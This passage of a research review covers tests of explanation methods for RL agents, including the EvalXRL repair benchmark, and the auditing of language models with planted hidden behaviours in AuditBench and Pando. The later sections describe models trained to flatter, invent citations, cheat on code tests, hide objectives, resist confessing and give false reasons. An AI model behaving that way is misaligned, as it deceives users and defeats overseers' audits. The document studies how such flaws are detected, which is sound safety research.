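Seventy people took part online. The 33 in the control group watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. The other 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had expected. To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time.

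| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Inessential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference is statistically significant for each of the four changes, and the two groups took about the same time to answer. The hardest case was removing an object that the recipe didn't need. Only one of the 33 people in the control group got it right, and people who know the recipe have little reason to suspect such an object. The agent had presumably memorised the kitchen and was using the object as a landmark, which would be a shortcut much like relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong.

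People may not have needed a world model to do this well. The kitchen was always the same in training, so a photograph of the original kitchen would have contained the same clue. Giving a third group that photograph would have shown whether the generated pictures helped any more than the photograph did.

Participants who saw the generated pictures also reported more trust, which is an odd goal when they had just watched an agent fail four times.

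Singh and colleagues hope people could use such pictures to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. Putting the missing object back would probably get the coffee made, but the agent would still fail the next time someone moved the object.

### Five measures for debugging

Gyevnar and Towers list five ways to measure how well an explanation helps people debug an agent.

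| Measure | What the person does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next action or actions | One action reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Picks the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Predicts what the agent will try to achieve in its next few actions | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
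| Counterfactual policy | Identifies a change to the state that would alter the agent's action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Time taken | Answers one of the other questions against the clock | The measurements are very noisy |

The coffee experiment is like the counterfactual measure in reverse, since participants saw the agent's behaviour change and had to say what caused it. In the cannon experiment, participants were asked directly what was wrong with the agent, and none of the five measures includes that question.

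Gyevnar and Towers also advise researchers to include a group that sees no explanation, because people may do well by guessing or because of some bias in the questions. They suggest that in some studies, a sentence stating the agent's next action could serve as this baseline. The Ms. Pacman goal study included such sentences as one of its four explanations. If they count as the baseline, the saliency maps did worse than the baseline.

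### Repair as the test

Rachum and colleagues propose scoring an explanation method by how well a developer can use it to repair a broken agent. The developer does not have to say what the fault was. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is based on the idea that "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks". They cite the blind-cannon experiment and the Frogger agents as precedents, although people in those studies only had to judge the agents.

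The developer in EvalXRL is a language model working as a coding agent. It receives a deliberately broken agent, the source code and one explanation method, along with the method's papers, documentation and tools. It can run experiments, use the method repeatedly with different settings, retrain the agent and submit a repair. A separate container, which the coding agent can't alter, then runs the repaired agent and measures its performance. Neither container has internet access.

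Rachum and colleagues plan three settings. Treasure Grid is a six-by-six board with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1 and pits that subtract 5. In the other two, an agent cools a datacentre or controls traffic lights.

| Setting | Malfunction | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | Reward clipping | Large and small treasures count the same in training |
| Treasure Grid | Short-sightedness | The discount factor γ is 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
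| Treasure Grid | Reward imbalance | A large treasure earns 1.5 points instead of 10 |
| Treasure Grid | Reward hacking | A penalty for each step makes it pay to hover near small treasures |
| Datacentre | Sensor drift | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high |
| Datacentre | Change of conditions | The agent trained on summer weather but runs in winter |
| Traffic lights | Change of conditions | The agent trained on quiet roads but runs at rush hour |
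| Traffic and datacentre | Reward hacking | The agent switches settings back and forth to improve a momentary measure while longer-term results get worse |

A bug in a single number, the discount factor γ, can change an agent's behaviour. A reward *k* steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, so a 10-point treasure five steps away is worth about 9.5 points with γ = 0.99 and about 0.02 with γ = 0.3. The agent with γ = 0.3 will always take a small treasure next to it instead.

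Sensor drift is the most similar of these faults to blindness, but it leaves the agent with more information because the true temperature is always the reading minus five. An agent trained with the faulty sensor from the start could learn to correct for the error, whereas no such correction can recover pixels that a mask has set to zero. The drift should therefore do the most harm if it begins after training.

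### The two controls and the repair score

EvalXRL compares every method with two controls. In one, the coding agent has no explanation method and works only from the code, the flawed agent's parameters and its own experiments. In the other, it receives a plain description of the fault. The second control should do very well but may fall short of a perfect repair, since the coding agent may know what is wrong and still be unable to fix it.

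If *P* stands for performance on the agent's task, then

repair score = (*P*(repaired) − *P*(broken)) / (*P*(clean) − *P*(broken))

where "clean" refers to an agent without the malfunction. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Suppose the broken agent scores 20 points, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80. The repair score is (80 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.75.

The main result is the method's gain over the control with no method. If a coding agent reaches 0.75 with the method's explanation and 0.60 without any explanation on the same fault, the method has added 0.15. If a coding agent that has been told the fault reaches 0.90, knowing the fault adds 0.30, and the method has supplied half of that gain.

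Rachum and colleagues also plan to report the score without the limits at 0 and 1, because a repair can make an agent worse. In the same example, a "repaired" agent with 10 points would score −0.125 without the limits and 0 with them. They predict that at least one method will do worse than using no method on at least one malfunction. This could happen if a method correctly reports a symptom that isn't the cause and the coding agent spends its time on that symptom.

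All of this is a design, with no results yet. The paper describes a pilot as the immediate next step, but no pilot appears to be public as of early December 2026.

#### Scoring a repair of the blind agent

The blind Space Invaders agent was a good test case for Olson and colleagues because its score was almost equal to the normal agent's, but this would make it a poor one for EvalXRL. The denominator of the fraction would be close to zero, so small changes in score would have large effects. Suppose the flawed agent scored 990 and the normal one 1,000. If the flawed agent then scored 1,000 in the next batch of games without any repair, it would count as perfectly repaired. If it scored 985, it would get −0.5 before the limits were applied.

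Researchers could avoid this by scoring the agent in a version of the game where its blindness makes it lose points. The design permits this because it allows a separate scoring function. They would first have to find such a version, for example by moving the cannon unexpectedly during play.

The coding agent might also find the fault without any explanation. The mask is an explicit instruction in the public training program, so a competent programmer would notice it quickly. The same could be true of the drifting temperature sensor, because Rachum and colleagues insert the error into the function that supplies the agent's observations. However, they chose malfunctions that they believe require reasoning about behaviour as well as reading code. The control with no explanation method will show whether that is true. If the coding agent scores 0.95 on a fault in that control, an explanation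 method can add at most 0.05.

### What a repair score may leave out

Rachum and colleagues wrote the malfunctions themselves, and faults in deployed systems are often messier. They mention errors in data flow and mismatches between training and deployment software. A method that helps with a wrong discount factor may not help with these. Real faults from public issue trackers would be more representative, but they are often hard to separate from the details of one project.

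A coding agent also takes in explanations differently from a person. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help the coding agent is unlikely to help people, though success with the agent wouldn't guarantee success with people. The first claim seems doubtful for pictures, because people can see at a glance that the coloured highlights never touch the cannon, whereas a language model may handle the same images badly and do better with a table of numbers. The planned check with about 12 people who know software engineering should help settle this.

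The language model may also have learned about the bugs in training, since clipped rewards and badly set discount factors are textbook cases. Cutting off its internet access doesn't remove that knowledge. Rachum and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 reproduced from memory the exact parts of a well-known circuit that researchers use to evaluate interpretability tools. They plan to check what the model can identify from a description alone, and to add new combinations of bugs that can't have been in its training data.

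The coding agent receives each method packaged with instructions and examples, so it is unclear whether a comparison tests the method or the whole package. Better documentation alone could raise a method's score. The researchers suggest testing each method with a long and a short version of its package to see how much the documentation affects the score.

### Planted bugs in image classifiers

EvalXRL adapts an approach already tried on image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug and checked whether saliency maps and similar methods could reveal them. To plant a misleading cue, they put every bird in the training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty skies and empty forests with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

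The maps highlighted the backgrounds, but they were little use for finding mislabelled training images. The map for a mislabelled image and the map from a network trained on the correct label had a similarity of between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each one. They rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the type of map. Most said they had decided from the classifier's wrong answers, which they could see beside the maps. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, and some people still recommended it. As with the discarded Space Invaders agents, obviously poor performance revealed that something was wrong with the classifiers trained on wrong labels. People were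 least sure about the reliance on backgrounds, the defect for which they most needed the explanation.

In their 2022 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues added a less visible cue, a blurred background. The methods did poorly at revealing it even when the researchers tested for it directly. For visible cues, the researchers advise users to start with a specific suspicion and examine images that contain the suspected cue. On images without it, the maps for the defective and normal networks were often too similar to reveal the defect. This advice is sound, but users still have to come up with the suspicion themselves.

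### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers now plant flaws in language models too, and ask auditors to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-workers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, and three did. Human teams can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers increasingly use AI auditors. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found seven of ten implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models in parallel.

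Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of this kind in *AuditBench*. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This scoring is more lenient than that of the cannon question, which allowed one answer.

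The investigator could always chat with the model. The table shows how often the investigator found the behaviour with chat alone and with some of the tools the researchers added.

| Tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper that writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
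| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. They did no better than chat alone without the helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The chart in the cannon experiment helped people in a similar way, by collecting many small observations in one place.

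#### Why good tools didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but did not improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

The investigator often did not use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could make a model continue raw text, it never did.

Some tools also distracted the investigator. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads instead of asking its own questions.

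In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable features, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The nine people who picked the flawed Space Invaders agent with CSE but named the wrong object made a similar mistake.

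Tools that look inside a network did help in some cases. One set of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. For one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. With two of the tools that had a prompt-writing helper, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

#### Is it better just to ask?

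If a model's explanations of its own decisions are truthful, other tools may be unnecessary. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling the explanations their models gave. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten labelled facts. In one made-up example, a model breaks a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

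A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and the rest had no training in explaining their answers. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

| Help given | Model not trained to explain | True reasons | False reasons |
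|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model for its reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the most useful tools were gradients and relevance patching. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, and relevance patching is a more refined way of assigning credit to those parts. The last three tools never beat the ten decisions alone by more than half a point.

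Relevance patching revealed more than the accuracy scores show. Zhong and colleagues also scored, out of 100, how well the agent identified the facts a model used. For models not trained to explain themselves, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4, while accuracy rose by less than five points. The agent often identified the relevant facts but not the exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70.

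Zhong and colleagues also worked out why the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, helped so little. Its readings depended mainly on which fact it was applied to, and hardly at all on whether the model used that fact. It would therefore tend to pick out the same facts in any model, much like a counterfactual generator that leaves the cannon in place for every agent. The researchers could detect this because they had many models with different known rules.

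#### Some planted flaws are easier to find

In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Its average success across all tools was 51.3 percent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then had the milder training against confessing. The average was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. For this harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. A researcher who tested only the easier models would have greatly overestimated the tools.

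Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, while a behaviour that develops in ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

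*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditing agent that could only question models with planted biases was more successful when the models stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Some audits may therefore succeed more because the model readily states its bias than because the auditor is skilled.
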